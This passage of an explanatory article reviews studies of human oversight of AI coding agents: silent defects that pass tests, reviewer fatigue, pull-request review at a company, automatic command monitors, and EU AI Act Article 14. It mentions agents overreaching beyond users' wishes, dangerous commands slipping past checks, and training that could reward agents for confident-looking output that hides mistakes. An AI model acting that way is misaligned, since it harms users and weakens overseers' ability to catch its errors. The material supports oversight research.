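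To show that selective intervention works, researchers would need to know how many failures users miss at each level of experience. The nearest evidence is a small experiment with 36 programmers, in which those with more experience of AI agents were no better at finding defects.

### Defects that pass the tests

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while an agent worked. Several didn't notice how poorly they were checking until something went visibly wrong.

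The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In every task, a coding agent wrote a function and put it directly into the file. Each round included one correct function, one with a silent defect and one with a visible defect, in an order that varied between participants. The visible defect made an automatic test fail, and a comment explained the problem. Code with the silent defect passed the test but broke a written requirement. In a billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

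Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them the test covered only basic functions and did not guarantee the code was correct. After the first round, participants saw how well their three solutions had actually performed.

People fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, which was missing one result. The researchers traced how far people got in each task.

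| | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Almost everyone checked something in both rounds, but many checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work, could not have exposed the defect. In five tasks, people produced output that revealed the defect but did not understand what it meant, as may have happened to some of the students in the life-support simulation. In the second round, people checked about as often but understood more of what they found. Every participant received the same feedback, so the improvement may have come from feedback, practice or both.

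Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. Of the 43 confidence ratings they gave after missing the silent defect, 34 (79 percent) were 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence barely changed after they saw their first-round results. Eye movements and heart measurements also did not reliably distinguish the tasks in which people found the defect from those in which they missed it. People spent nearly twice as long on defects they fixed as on those they didn't (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into fixing them.

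Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

#### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and looks like complacency returning after a single success.

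But the 11 tasks came from only six people. Fixing three more defects would have raised their rate to 36 percent, close to the study's overall 39 percent. People fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible one in a round and 40 percent of those that came after, so seeing a failure first had no overall benefit. The silent defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8 to 75 percent. The comparison still held after an adjustment for difficulty, but the researchers rightly call it suggestive.

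The main result is firmer, though it comes from short exercises with little at stake. One participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious. But participants also had much more reason to suspect any particular piece of code than someone who uses a good agent every day, because two-thirds of the agent's functions were faulty and participants knew that the test was incomplete.

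### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse the longer people use agents, because overseeing an agent gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

The argument has three steps. First, an agent produces too much for its user to follow, so the user relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. Second, because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice and becomes worse at judging it, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would. Third, developers may train later agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training will reward agents for looking that way, which makes their mistakes harder to catch.

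The experiments on approval prompts and silent defects provide good support for the first step. Most of the evidence for the second step comes from other uses of AI and automation, including a study that linked writing essays with a language model to weaker brain connectivity. If the second step also happens to programmers, it would matter because skill helped people find silent defects. But nobody has yet followed the same people for years to see whether they get worse at catching an agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues themselves present the training loop as a potential risk.

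#### Twice the output without a higher share of reversals

If supervising agents wore people down, a company that relied heavily on agents might accept more bad code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied such a company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

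The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

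The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automatic review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Reviewers seem to have run out of time rather than stopped caring. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. The company had 1.5 times as many reviewers as before but 3.1 times as many pull requests, so if every reviewer had kept commenting at the same rate, the share of pull requests with a comment would have fallen from 39 to about 19 percent. It actually fell to 21 percent. Reviewers also weren't especially lenient with AI-authored changes, which received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

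*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern at 224 organisations that develop AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor.

He and colleagues provide good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Their evidence against a slow decline is much weaker, because developers can reverse a bad change only if someone notices it. Suppose 2 in 100 changes are seriously wrong and developers notice and reverse half of them. If the rate of bad changes doubles to 4 in 100 but developers notice only a quarter, they still reverse 1 in 100. A security hole or a design that makes later work harder may go unnoticed for years, and the most recent changes had been in use for only weeks when the study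 ended.

Developers can also repair a bad change without reversing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but they made up a smaller share of a much larger total.

### Remedies and replies

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy, most of which they borrow from earlier research:

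- Software can make people think before they approve, for example by asking them to record their own view first or to name the assumption that an approval rests on.
- It can save their attention for important decisions, by letting the agent do routine work within set limits and presenting related changes together.
- Employers can monitor the quality of oversight, by tracking how long people spend on reviews or planting known errors.
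- Training can teach people what mistakes to expect, and regular work without AI can preserve their skills.
- Breaks, rotation and shifts can limit fatigue.
- The person who oversees an agent should not be someone who benefits from approving its work, and employers should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies, and they warn that monitoring people's reviews is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse. People rejected plans at a high rate, which gives some support to asking them for fewer and larger decisions. Setting limits in advance has less support. In Yan's experiment, people who first wrote their own rules stopped less overreach than people who only answered prompts, by 25 percentage points in the initial randomised sample. Many of them had set their rules to ask again later, and they then approved two-thirds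 of the overreaching actions they saw. Many companies, including the one He and colleagues studied, would find the remedy on output targets the hardest to accept.

The paper responds to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that an agent acts instead of returning results for a person to judge, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn to handle them. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people have to read and judge an explanation, which is what tired users stop doing, and that no interface can fix an employer's schedules or incentives. The third is that agents will become so well aligned with people's wishes that they won't need oversight. The reply is that nobody has shown this, and that training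 on people's approvals can't achieve it if the approvals are careless.

#### When software does the checking

Mitchell and colleagues recommend software that checks an agent's actions as a supplement to human review. But in Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 percent. The automatic check also worked as well late in a session as it did early on.

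The testers would have added very little to the protection the software gave. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that the software blocked, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Together, the software and the testers would have stopped 89.6 percent of the commands, compared with 89.0 percent for the software alone. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

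In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, Anthropic found that the software let 17 percent through. It often detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. These are the rarest and most consequential decisions, and approving routine commands prepares people poorly for them.

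Software could still make human review easier by choosing which actions people see. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check flags 89 percent of dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of harmless ones. A user who saw only flagged actions would review about five per 1,000, and about 18 percent of those would be dangerous, compared with 0.1 percent if the user saw every action. Both changes should help people stay attentive. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tests by Anthropic. The user would also not see the dangerous actions that the check missed.

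### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

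The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date when Article 14, its human oversight requirement, would start to apply to most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not cover most of the people described here.

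Knowing that a system can fail is also a weak safeguard. The students in the life-support simulation knew that their aid could be wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants knew that the test was incomplete, but many in both groups still accepted faulty results. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance rules for listing what overseers must be able to do with little attention to whether people can realistically do it at each decision. A provider could test this by measuring how many known errors its overseers catch, but Article 14 does not explicitly require it to.
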